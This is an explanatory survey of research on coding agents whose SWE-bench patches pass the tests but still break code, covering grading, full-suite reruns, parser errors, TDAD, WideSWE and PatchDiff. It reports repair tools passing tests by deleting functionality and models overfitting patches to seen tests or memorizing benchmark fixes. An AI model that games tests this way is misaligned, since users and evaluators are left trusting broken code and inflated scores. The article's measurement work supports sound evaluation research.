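# Measuring What Coding Agents Break When Their Patches Pass the Tests

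## What a resolved patch is, and what can still be broken

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands until it produces a patch, a set of line-by-line changes to the code. Researchers who compare agents have thousands of patches to judge, too many to read, so they rely on automated tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and checks the result. Tests cover only the cases somebody wrote down, so a patch can pass them all and still break something that used to work or leave part of the bug unfixed. Since 2025, several studies have tried to measure how often agents' patches do this.

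### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the benchmark that much of this research is based on. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge into the code) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's test files. They then split each one in two. The changes to the program became the **reference fix**, which other papers call the gold, golden or oracle patch, and the changes to the test files became the hidden tests.

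Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests with and without the reference fix to find out which ones were relevant to the issue. A **fail-to-pass test** fails without the fix and passes with it, so it checks whether a patch solves the issue. A **pass-to-pass test** passes both times, so it checks whether existing behavior survives. They excluded pull requests that had no fail-to-pass tests, which left 2,294 tasks.

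An agent receives the issue text, which averages 195 words, and a snapshot of the repository from just before the developers' fix. It does not receive that fix or the new tests. When the agent finishes, the benchmark's software applies the patch and runs both groups of tests. The patch counts as **resolved** if all of them pass and gets no credit otherwise. Nobody reads the patch. The agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks with a resolved patch.

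In 2024 a smaller, screened version replaced the original for most purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a severe complaint from any one of them was enough to remove it. The screening eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of those that remained. The developers had to judge whether the issue was clear enough and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They could only use a free-form comment to report a test that was too easy to pass, so the screening did much less to keep incorrect patches from passing than to keep valid ones from being rejected.

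In one of OpenAI's examples of a good task, the function `kernS` in the algebra library SymPy crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The developers' pull request added a single assertion for the issue, on that same expression. An annotator gave it the best possible rating because it would "cover all possible solutions". The annotator was right that the assertion wouldn't reject good patches, but it doesn't test whether a patch also handles other expressions of the same shape.

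Passing the pass-to-pass tests does not establish that an edit "has not inadvertently broken unrelated sections of the codebase", although OpenAI says it does. The average SWE-bench repository has 438,000 lines of code outside its tests, while the median task has 51 tests of prior functionality. About 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, point out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the pull request changed.

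Most of the tasks are small, which probably limits the damage a patch can do. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that annotators expected 39% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. The reference fixes change 5 lines on average in the first group and 14 in the second. Results from this benchmark may therefore be weak evidence about large features or rewrites.

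### One function, four outcomes

An invented example shows how a patch can pass the tests and still break something. A calendar program has a function that converts a typed duration to minutes. It accepts "45" and "1:30", and also "-15", which the program uses for reminders 15 minutes before an event. A second function prints the result.

```python
def minutes(text):
    if ":" in text:
        h, m = text.split(":")
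        return int(h) * 60 + int(m)
    return int(text)

def label(n):
    return str(n) + " min"
```

A user opens an issue: durations written with an h do not work, for example "1h30" crashes. The developers' reference fix replaces the h with a colon and treats missing minutes as zero, so that "2h" works too. An agent submits this instead:

```python
import re

def minutes(text):
    parts = re.findall(r"\d+", text)   # every run of digits
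    if len(parts) == 2:
        return int(parts[0]) * 60 + int(parts[1])
    return int(parts[0])

def label(n):
    return f"{n} min"
```

The hidden fail-to-pass test checks that "1h30" gives 90. Two pass-to-pass tests check "45" and "1:30". All three pass, and the patch is resolved. Other inputs fare differently:

| Input | Before any patch | Reference fix | Agent's patch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
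| "1h30" | error | 90 | 90 | the reported case, solved |
| "-15" | -15 | -15 | 15 | collateral regression |
| "2h" | error | 120 | 2 | partial fix |
| "1H30" | error | error | 90 | harmless divergence |

The lost minus sign, which makes reminders go off after the event, is a **collateral regression**: behavior that worked before, that the task did not ask to change, and that the patch breaks. The patch is also a **partial fix**, one that solves the reported case but not every case the issue covers. It silently turns "2h" into two minutes, which is arguably worse than the old crash. The agent's patch also accepts the capital letter in "1H30", which the developers' version rejects. Nobody asked for this, but it seems harmless. The rewritten `label` function prints exactly what it did before and is an **unneeded edit**, a block of the patch that one can revert without making the task's tests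 fail.

The agent's patch and the reference fix behave differently on each of the inputs "-15", "2h" and "1H30". Such an input is called a **behavioral divergence**, whether or not the difference is an error.

Three tests are few, even for a five-line function. Digits, a colon, an h and a minus sign can form 402,233 different strings of one to five characters, most of them nonsense, and the tests cover three. Nobody could list the correct answer for every string, and a real repository has thousands of functions that call one another, so adding tests covers more of the possible inputs but never all of them.

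How much a check can find depends on how it works:

- Fail-to-pass tests can expose a partial fix, but only if one of them contains the missed case. Somebody would have had to write a test for "2h".
- Rerunning the project's existing tests can expose the collateral regression, if one of them uses a negative number. It cannot expose the partial fix, because "2h" never worked and no old test expects 120.
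- A **differentiating test**, which passes under one of two patches and fails under the other, can expose all three divergences. It cannot sort them. Running the original program as well does not settle the matter, since on "-15" and on "1H30" the pattern is the same: the old program agrees with the reference fix, and the agent's patch differs from both.
- Reverting each edit and rerunning the tests picks out the change to `label`, which no comparison of outputs would ever reveal.

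Reverting edits can also misclassify useful ones. If the agent had added a separate line to handle "2h" properly, this method would have labelled that line unneeded too, because no test contains "2h". *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) uses this method and therefore treats the share of unneeded edits as an upper bound on real excess.

Telling the lost minus sign apart from the accepted capital letter requires **adjudication**, in which someone reads the requirements and decides whether each difference is an error. A maintainer reviewing the patch could in principle catch all four outcomes, given enough time and attention.

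Each of these checks relies on a **test oracle**, which determines the correct outcome of a test. The oracle may be an assertion, the reference fix, a specification or a person. The choice matters because the old program is a fair oracle only for behavior that should stay the same, not for behavior that should change. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that fits this distinction. When researchers gave a repair tool additional generated tests, the tool introduced fewer regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases. Incomplete fixes improved in two cases and got worse in two. A method can therefore be good at preventing collateral regressions without improving partial fixes, and a study that counts both as "incorrect patches" hides this.

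A **regression rate** is also unclear unless its denominator is given. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, each for a project with 200 passing tests, and five of the patches break one test each. The rate is 0.025% if it counts tests (5 in 20,000) and 5% if it counts patches (5 in 100).

### The same problem in automated program repair

Software engineers knew long before coding agents that a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. Automated program repair is a field of software engineering that builds tools to fix bugs without a programmer. Many of its older tools use a generate-and-validate scheme. They take a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and try small changes to the program until every test passes. Researchers in the field call a patch that passes its validation tests a **plausible patch**, whether or not it is correct, so a resolved patch on SWE-bench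 is a plausible patch.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the published patches of three such tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Many did not pass the tests. Of 414 GenProg patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one test input, and had been accepted because some test scripts checked only that the program ended without an error code. Among the plausible patches, meaning those that gave the right output on every test input, 104 of 110 from GenProg, 37 of 44 from RSRepair and 22 of 27 from AE amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct ones for two.

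Qi and colleagues explain that often only one test exercised the faulty feature, so removing the feature made the failure go away. In the image library libtiff, the fault lay in a check against integer overflow. The tools deleted the check, which reopened a security hole that an attacker could use to run arbitrary code. A patch for gzip left it unable to decompress non-empty files. Qi and colleagues also wrote a tool called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects, as many as AE and more than the other two tools, and correct patches for three. In the terms used above, most of these patches introduced collateral regressions that no test covered.

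The same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, measured the damage by using two test suites per program, one to guide the repair and a held-out one to evaluate it. The study used 998 buggy versions of six short C programs, all homework from a first-year programming class. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements, and a tool generated the other from a model solution. The median GenProg patch passed all of the guiding tests, by construction, and 75.0% of the held-out tests. Guiding suites with better coverage led to better patches. For programs that already passed most tests, the tools were at least as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. That last result is the most relevant to a mature repository, where nearly everything works before the patch, although programs of 13 to 24 lines are limited evidence about such repositories.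 Students who fixed their own programs also overfitted to the tests.

### What changes with coding agents

GenProg could try many candidate patches against the failing test. An agent on SWE-bench gets a prose description of the issue instead. It can run the repository's existing tests and write new ones, but the tests that came with the developers' fix stay hidden, so it cannot search for the easiest change that passes them. The agent is therefore less likely to pass by deleting whole features, but more likely to go wrong by misreading the issue. Its own tests offer limited protection, because a test that Wu and colleagues describe as "newly generated" may rest on the same misreading as the patch.

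An experiment in their audit indicates the size of this effect. A repair system produced patches for 449 tasks, and a second system generated tests from the issues. Among the patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o failed the hidden tests. When the models could revise their patches in response to the generated tests, the failures rose to 64 of 251 and 71 of 198. More patches also passed both sets of tests, up from 179 to 187 and from 118 to 127, so revision helped somewhat but made a pass on the generated tests less informative. Both models are old, and these failure rates may not hold for current ones.

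Scores have risen a lot since 2023, when the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested resolved 1.96% of the original tasks, about 45 patches. In the November 2026 study by Goel and colleagues, 18 models running in GitHub's Copilot CLI agent resolved between 64.0% and 89.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 320 to 447 patches. On SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with the same kind of grading, OpenAI says leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

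Models' rising scores on SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect memorization. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it probed could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the issue text for some tasks, and OpenAI has stopped publishing scores on the benchmark. A model that has memorized the developers' fix may also break less than it would in unfamiliar code, so error rates measured on these tasks could understate those in ordinary work. Even so, many more resolved patches could now be wrong. If one in ten were, the best model of 2023 would have had four or five bad patches among 2,294 tasks, and the best in the 2026 study would have about 45 among 500.

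## Existing tests rerun after the patch: pass-to-pass lists and full test suites

A project's existing tests are the easiest way to find collateral regressions, because the tests and their expected results already exist. SWE-bench runs only some of them, as pass-to-pass tests, and its software has parsed some of the results incorrectly. Researchers who ran the remaining tests or corrected the parsing errors found wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted.

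### How SWE-bench picks the tests

SWE-bench builds each task's pass-to-pass list from test runs with and without the reference fix. These runs include only the test files that the pull request changed, so tests in other files are never on the list. This saves a lot of computing time on large projects, and the changed files are likely to be relevant because developers usually add a new test next to older tests of the same feature. But other parts of a program often depend on the function that a patch changes. Suppose the calendar program has one test file for durations and another for reminders, including a reminder set to "-15". If the developers add their "1h30" test to the durations file, SWE-bench would never run the reminders file, and the agent's patch would count as resolved even though it fails the "-15" test.

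Requiring a test to pass in both runs protects agents from unfair failures, since some fixes have to change behavior that an old test checks. But building the list requires the reference fix. As Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, a repair system can run all of the project's old tests, but it does not know which of them should still pass once the issue is solved.

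### The whole suite, run on 877 resolved patches

Wang and colleagues measured how much the short list misses. They examined all 877 resolved patches that three agents from late 2024 produced on SWE-bench Verified. For each one, they ran all of the repository's test files with the agent's patch and with the reference fix, and recorded any test that failed with the agent's patch but passed with the reference fix.

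Some of these failures were false alarms. A flaky test passes or fails at random, so Wang and colleagues reran each suspicious test 20 times with the reference fix to remove the flaky ones. They also excluded patches that failed only tests of coding style, such as whether a line ends in a stray space. That left 68 patches, or 7.8%.

| Agent | Resolved patches | Failed a test in the full suite | Score before | Score after |
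|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| Learn-by-Interact | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

The three agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points, so the short list had exaggerated how good they were, but their ranking did not change.

A few flaky tests may remain after filtering. A test that fails at random 3% of the time still has about a 54% chance of passing 20 times in a row. But such a test counts against a patch only if it also fails in the agent's run, so the effect is probably small.

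Some of the 68 patches that Wang and colleagues describe as collateral regressions may not be. They compared each patch with the reference fix, not with the original program, so an old test that already failed before the fix, and that only the reference fix repaired, would look like a regression too. Such tests are probably rare in well-maintained projects, but the example they chose shows that the label can be debatable even when no such test is involved.

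The example is CodeStory's patch for django-13279. The patch was supposed to make Django, a framework for building websites, encode sessions (the data a site keeps about a visitor between page views) in its older "legacy" format when the setting `DEFAULT_HASHING_ALGORITHM` is `sha1`. It passed all the tests in the files that the pull request had changed. It failed a developer test elsewhere that exercises `_legacy_decode`, the existing function for reading the old format, apparently because the patch's encoder wrote data that this function could not read.

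This is a serious fault, since there is little point in writing the old format if the old decoder can't read it. But the fault is in the code that the issue asked for, so it could be counted either as a collateral regression, because an old test fails, or as a bad fix that an old test happened to expose. The 68 patches are therefore best described as wrong patches that existing tests can catch. Most of them probably damage behavior outside the issue.

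Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks run all developer tests by default, excluding those that do not check functionality. This would be an easy improvement, but the differentiating tests they generated expose many differences that the full suites do not.

### Errors in reading the test log

Errors in reading test logs also affected the pass-to-pass lists. SWE-bench's developers wrote a separate parser for each project, averaging 23 lines, to extract the results from the text log that the tests print. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that these parsers often failed when a test printed extra messages or when its log entry ran over several lines.

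In django-13710, for example, the log has the test name `test_immutable_content_type` on one line and a description of the test, followed by "ok", on the next. The parser took the text before "ok" as the test's name, so the pass-to-pass list contains a test called "Regression for #9362". In django-15278, the same error affected 55 pass-to-pass tests.

A wrong name is harmless by itself if the parser makes the same mistake every time. But if two tests have the same description, the later result can overwrite the earlier one. A test can also drop off the list, and then no patch can fail it.

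Yu and colleagues wrote a parser that searches back through the log until it finds text formatted like a test name. It changed the lists for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the original benchmark. They then regraded the patches that agents had submitted to the two public leaderboards. With the old parser, 79 wrong patches had passed on Verified and 64 on Lite. Some tasks belong to both selections, so adding these numbers could count some patches twice.

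The fault affected more than half of the tasks but changed few verdicts. Going by their published scores, the 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard had about 3,450 resolved patches in total, and the 64 wrong patches are just under 2% of those. The new parser also corrected the fail-to-pass lists, so some of the wrong patches may be incomplete fixes that broke nothing. Wu and colleagues recommend that evaluations keep the test names, individual results and logs so that others can tell a skipped or misread test from one that passed.

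### Counting tests or counting patches

Wang and colleagues counted broken patches, while other researchers count broken tests. Suppose that an agent writes n patches, and that patch i faces pᵢ pass-to-pass tests and breaks bᵢ of them. Then:

- test-level regression rate = (b₁ + … + bₙ) / (p₁ + … + pₙ)
- patch-level regression rate = (number of patches with bᵢ ≥ 1) / n

The two rates can rank agents in opposite orders. In this invented case, each agent writes ten patches, and each patch faces 100 tests:

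| Agent | What breaks | Test-level rate | Patch-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one patch breaks 60 tests | 6.0% (60 of 1,000) | 10% (1 of 10) |
| B | four patches break 2 tests each | 0.8% (8 of 1,000) | 40% (4 of 10) |

Agent A looks worse than B by the test-level rate but better by the patch-level rate. I would worry more about B if the project runs only some of its tests before accepting a change.

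 Almost any selection of tests will expose a patch that breaks 60 of them, while a patch that breaks two can easily slip through.

The test-level rate also gives more weight to tasks with long test lists. One patch that prevents a module from loading can make hundreds of tests fail at once and outweigh all the agent's other patches.

### TDAD and the test-first instruction

This happened in the experiments in *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026). The TDAD tool analyzes a repository and writes a text file listing the tests relevant to each source file. After editing the code, the agent looks up the files it changed, runs the tests listed for them and fixes anything it broke before submitting the patch.

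Alonso and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model, on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using a compressed version on consumer hardware. They ran the agent with its ordinary prompt, with an added instruction to write tests before code, and with that instruction plus the test map.

| | Ordinary prompt | Test-first instruction | Test-first plus map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
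| Pass-to-pass tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Test-level regression rate | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke a test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Patch-level regression rate | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.8% |
| Issues solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |

Alonso and colleagues emphasize that the number of broken tests fell from 562 to 155. Over the same comparison, the share of non-empty patches that broke tests rose from 30.2% to 33.8% (the paper prints 33.3%, but 25 of 74 is 33.8%). They attribute the rise to a smaller denominator, because the calculation leaves out empty patches and the agent submitted nothing on 26 tasks with the map, compared with 14 before. That explains the higher rate, but the number of patches that broke tests fell only from 26 to 25.

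Nearly all of the drop comes from two tasks in the astronomy library Astropy. With its ordinary prompt, the agent broke all 322 tests on astropy-13977 and all 80 on astropy-8872. With the map, it broke 12 tests on astropy-13977 and submitted no patch for astropy-8872. Without these two tasks, the totals are 160 broken tests with the ordinary prompt and 143 with the map, and the test-level rates are 1.8% and 1.7%.

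With the test-first instruction alone, the agent broke the most tests, 799, and solved no more issues than with the ordinary prompt. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions used up space that a small model needed for the code, and that the agent attempted larger changes without knowing which tests to check. Both explanations are plausible, but four patches that failed all their tests account for 683 of the 799. This kind of total failure happened three times with the ordinary prompt, five times with the test-first instruction and once with the map. These numbers are too small to show that the instruction does harm or that the map prevents it, and Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests. In a second trial, on 25 tasks with a different small model, the agent broke no tests with or without the map.

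### Break rates of larger models

Larger models break existing tests too, at least on demanding work. In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) gave seven agents 199 tasks on Scorch, a Python library of about 11,000 lines that compiles operations on tensors (arrays of numbers). All but five of the tasks require adding a new feature. TensorBench runs the full test suite on every patch, along with any tests the agent added. The suite has 160 to 280 test functions, most of which run an operation on random data and compare the result with that of a trusted implementation. Scorch's operations share much of their compiler code, so a mistake there tends to show up in many tests.

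Claude Opus 4.7 broke at least one existing test on 16% of the tasks (roughly 32), compared with 27% (roughly 54) for its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's models, which ran in its Codex agent, improved less evenly. Yan and Kjolstad report that patches that broke an existing test made up between 44.1% (GPT-5.3-Codex) and 65.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of each agent's failures. Every such patch counts as a failure, so multiplying an agent's percentage by its failure rate gives the share of all tasks on which it broke an existing test. That share is 28% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two OpenAI models, the reported range gives only bounds, which are 27% to 40% for GPT-5.4 and 18% to 27% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 therefore broke existing tests at best slightly less often than GPT-5.3-Codex and may have done so more often, although it passed 77 tasks to the older model's 72.

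GPT-5.5 also had the most failures, 19, in which every test the agent had written passed but an existing test broke. These failures are close to pure collateral regressions.

The task descriptions included an instruction not to run the test suite, but nothing enforced it. The break rates may therefore be higher than in ordinary work, where an agent can run the tests and fix what it broke. The rates also come from a single library whose parts depend heavily on one another.

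Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WideSWE*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 60 bug fixes and 60 features. Each task requires changes in two or three related repositories, and each repository has its own fail-to-pass tests and usually its own pass-to-pass tests. The table gives the share of repositories in which at least one pass-to-pass test failed after the agent had finished:

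| Model and agent program | Bug fixes | Features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Codex CLI | 4.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Code | 8.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 7.4% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 10.2% | 21.2% |

Every agent did worse on features than on bug fixes, and for most the rate at least doubled. The developers' patches were generally larger for features, so the agents probably had to change more code and had more chances to break something. SWE-bench Verified may hide some of this damage because its tasks are small. It also gives each task a fresh copy of the repository. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that when agents instead work through a chain of requests on the same code, most of the tests they break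 belong to their own earlier work.

Gemini 3.8 Flash has the lowest regression rate on features because it often planned a change and never made it. It delivered the requested behavior in only 8 of 133 feature repositories. WideSWE counts an untouched repository as preserved, so an agent that does nothing gets a perfect regression score. TDAD excludes such cases from its calculation. Neither choice is wrong, but a regression rate means little unless it is reported with the success rate.

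WideSWE also contains a real case in which the two rates rank two models differently. On features, DeepSeek V4 Pro broke something in 22.1% of repositories and Claude Opus 5 in 14.2%, but Opus failed a larger share of its pass-to-pass tests, 12.0% compared with 5.3% for DeepSeek.

### Patches that solve the task and still break something

These rates include many patches that failed to deliver the requested behavior anyway. Someone with a patch that appears to work needs to know how often patches that do deliver the requested behavior also break something else.

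The counts below are derived from the percentages in WideSWE. Across the seven agents, a repository passed all of its fail-to-pass tests in 878 cases. In 27 of them (3.1%), a pass-to-pass test failed. The share was 2.3% for bug fixes and 4.0% for features. Pass-to-pass tests failed in 167 cases overall, so about five out of six broken repositories also lacked some of the requested behavior.

Ahmed and colleagues obtained higher figures with older models on the 449 tasks of TDD-Bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench Verified. They let the repair system use the developers' own tests for the issue, which SWE-bench normally hides. If a patch failed them, the model could revise it using the tests and the error log, for up to 15 rounds. They did not tell the model which of the project's existing tests had to keep passing. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 223 patches passed the issue's tests, but 13 of those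 (5.8%) failed an existing test that should have passed. With GPT-4o, 22 of 194 did (11.3%).

The experiment is only weak evidence that the models wrote narrow code to satisfy the tests they had seen. The procedure stops as soon as a patch passes, and revision succeeded for only 25 of Claude's patches and 28 of GPT-4o's. The others apparently passed at the first attempt, before the model had seen the tests, and the totals do not show which group the failures came from. The result is better evidence that passing even the developers' own tests for an issue is little assurance that the rest of the program still works.

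These percentages cover only the old tests that a benchmark runs. All 877 patches in the full-suite experiment had already passed their pass-to-pass lists, but 7.8% of the patches failed the full suite. Wu and colleagues argue that evaluations should report fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass results separately. SWE-bench's software already records both, but its leaderboard shows only the combined result.

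## PatchDiff: testing agent patches against the developers' fix

A project's existing tests can catch only the damage that someone thought to test for. Wang and colleagues wrote a program called PatchDiff to look for the rest. It has a language model compare an agent's patch with the developers' fix for the same issue and write new tests that pass with one and fail with the other. They ran it on the 877 resolved patches from their full-suite experiment, then read a sample of those that behaved differently from the developers' fix to decide which were wrong.

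### How PatchDiff looks for a difference

PatchDiff first compares the text of the agent's patch with the developers' fix. If the two are the same apart from comments, it skips the patch, since they cannot behave differently.

For every other patch, PatchDiff chooses functions to test from those that the developers' own tests call, because developers are more likely to have firm expectations about them. Many of the edited functions are internal helpers, and nobody may have decided what a helper should do with unusual input. To find suitable functions, PatchDiff makes one copy of the repository with the agent's patch and another with the reference fix, and runs all the test files in both. Whenever a test reaches an edited function, PatchDiff records the chain of calls that led there. The first function in the chain that does not belong to a test file becomes a *target function*.

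In the calendar program, `minutes` is a target because a test in the durations file calls it directly. If a test in the reminders file calls a function `set_reminder`, which calls `minutes`, `set_reminder` is also a target.

A widely used function can have many targets above it, and testing each one costs money, so PatchDiff keeps at most ten. It chooses those with the shortest call chains, because a model can more easily work out how an edit affects a function only one or two calls away. If no existing test reaches an edited function, that function has no target and PatchDiff cannot test it.

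The model also needs code that shows how the target works and how to call it. PatchDiff collects the unpatched source files that contain the target, the edited functions and the other functions in the recorded chains, then deletes the remaining functions to keep the prompt short. It also keeps the tests that call the target, because they show how to set up the objects the target needs, and adds a comment marking each line that calls it.

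The model was the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. It receives this code, both patches and an example call chain from each copy of the repository. PatchDiff prompts it to reason about how the two patches affect the target, then write a test file that passes under one patch and fails under the other. PatchDiff requests ten files per target, so a patch can get up to 100 files.

Many of these test files contain mistakes. If a file does not distinguish the patches and some of its tests fail under both, PatchDiff sends it back to the model with the results from the reference fix, up to twice, and requests a version that passes under that fix. For example, suppose the model writes a test for the calendar program that requires "2h" to give 200. The reference fix returns 120 and the agent's patch returns 2, so the test fails under both. The repaired test requires 120, so it passes under the reference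 fix and fails under the agent's patch. This step uses the reference fix as the test oracle, so the repaired test requires the reference fix's output even if that output is wrong.

PatchDiff then discards any test that reaches the edited code through a function other than a target, since developers may have no particular expectations about that function. To filter out flaky tests, it runs each remaining test 20 times under each patch and keeps only tests that pass all 20 times under one patch and fail at least once under the other.

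Wu and colleagues point out that this rule is asymmetric: it demands stability on the passing side but only one failure on the other. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a test fails at random with probability p under both patches, and let q = (1 − p)²⁰ be its chance of passing 20 times in a row. It then survives the filter with probability

2q(1 − q).

That chance is below 0.2% if p is 30%, but about one half if p is 3.4%. Such a mildly flaky test reaches the filter only if it gives different results in its initial run, which happens only about 7% of the time, so false divergences are probably rare. The rule also has the advantage of keeping tests that expose intermittent faults in a patch.

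### A point with an imaginary coordinate

CodeStory's patch for sympy-22714 shows what such a test can reveal. SymPy's `Point2D` class represents points in the plane. Their coordinates have to be real numbers, so SymPy uses the function `im` to extract the imaginary part of each coordinate and raises an error if it isn't zero.

SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it builds them, but users can turn this off with `evaluate(False)`. In that mode, `im(1)` remains an unsimplified expression instead of becoming 0, and Python treats the expression as true. SymPy therefore complained about imaginary coordinates even for the point (1, 2), and a user reported it. In simplified form, the check and the two patches look like this:

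```python
# before any patch
if any(im(a) for a in coords): raise ValueError

# reference fix
if any(im(a).is_zero is False for a in coords): raise ValueError

# agent's patch
if evaluate and any(im(a) for a in coords): raise ValueError
```

The reference fix raises the error only if SymPy can establish that the imaginary part is not zero. The agent's patch turns the check off whenever evaluation is off. Both get rid of the reported crash, and the benchmark's tests accept both. PatchDiff's test tries to create the point (I, 1), where I is the imaginary unit, with evaluation off:

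| Point | Before any patch | Reference fix | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), evaluation off | error | accepted | accepted |
| (I, 1), evaluation on | error | error | error |
| (I, 1), evaluation off | error | error | accepted |

The last row is a behavioral divergence. Wang and colleagues judge it a collateral regression because SymPy used to reject such points and accepting them was not part of the issue. SymPy's documentation supports their judgment, since it describes the `evaluate` flag for points as a way to keep decimal numbers from turning into exact fractions, which is unrelated to whether a coordinate is real.

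To reach this verdict from the patches alone, a reviewer would have to look up what `im` and `is_zero` return when evaluation is off. With the test, the reviewer only has to decide whether SymPy should accept one particular point, which is much easier.

The test alone is not enough to answer that question. As printed in the study, it only creates the point, so it passes with the agent's faulty patch and fails with the reference fix. Anyone adding it to the benchmark first has to change it to pass when SymPy raises the error.

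### 260 divergent patches, and 23 that PatchDiff missed

PatchDiff found at least one differentiating test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

| Agent | Resolved patches | Divergent | Divergent, but passed the full suite | Score | Score without divergent patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 91 (29.3%) | 74 | 62.2% | 44.0% |
| Learn-by-Interact | 301 | 97 (32.2%) | 81 | 60.2% | 40.8% |
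| OpenHands | 265 | 72 (27.2%) | 60 | 53.0% | 38.6% |

The last column leaves out every divergent patch, but a divergent patch can still be good, so the column is not a corrected score. Wang and colleagues note that Learn-by-Interact's lead over OpenHands shrinks from 7.2 points to 2.2 when the divergent patches are left out. This is weak evidence that the lead was undeserved, because with about 300 patches per agent, the difference between divergence rates of 32.2% and 27.2% could easily be due to chance.

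Of the 260 divergent patches, 215 had passed the full test suite, so the generated tests reach behavior that the developers' tests do not. But the full suite also caught patches that PatchDiff missed. Wu and colleagues worked out the overlap:

| | Passed the full suite | Failed the full suite |
|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff found a divergence | 215 | 45 |
| PatchDiff found none | 594 | 23 |

All 68 patches in the right-hand column are known to behave differently from the reference fix. PatchDiff detected a difference in 45 of them, so it missed about a third. If it missed the same share of all divergent patches, the true number would be about 393, or 45% of the 877. Even that may be too low, because for many of these 68 patches the model's prompt may have included the test that exposes the difference, and differences are presumably harder to find without that test. Two imperfect searches found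 no difference for the 594 patches in the bottom left, so some of those patches are probably wrong.

Wang and colleagues also compared PatchDiff with two general test generators. Pynguin searches for tests that run as much of the code as possible, and CoverUp has a language model write them. Both require Python 3.10 or newer, which only 14.8% of the benchmark's tasks use, so the comparison covers 133 patches:

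| Tool | Patches with generated tests | Patches with a differentiating test |
|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff | 117 | 56 |
| Pynguin | 3 | 0 |
| CoverUp | 40 | 0 |

Pynguin's zero is almost no evidence of how good its tests are, because it produced hardly any. On 93 patches it crashed with the same error, apparently because of a bug in Pynguin. CoverUp often failed to set up the environment a project needs, such as a database for Django, and it ran without the project's existing tests as examples.

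CoverUp found no differences for the 40 patches for which it did write tests, even though it used the same language model as PatchDiff. It worked only from the program with the reference fix and tried to run as much of each edited file as possible, so nothing directed it toward inputs on which two patches might behave differently. PatchDiff's advantage probably comes from showing the model both patches and asking it directly for a difference.

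PatchDiff found a divergence in 42% of these 133 patches, compared with 27% of the other 744, so the 133 are not typical of the whole set. Of the 16 patches that PatchDiff did not test, 15 were identical to the reference fix and one could not be parsed.

### What the agents did differently

Wang and colleagues sampled 77 of the 260 divergent patches to find out what caused the differences. The lead author compared each patch with the reference fix, split both into separate behavior changes, and paired the changes that altered the same thing, ignoring edits that only reorganized the code. The differentiating tests then helped identify which change caused the divergence.

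| Cause of the divergence | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behavior, but in different ways | 36 (46.8%) |
| The agent's patch changes something that the reference fix leaves alone | 21 (27.3%) |
| The two patches have no change in common | 16 (20.8%) |
| The agent's patch lacks a change that the reference fix makes | 4 (5.2%) |

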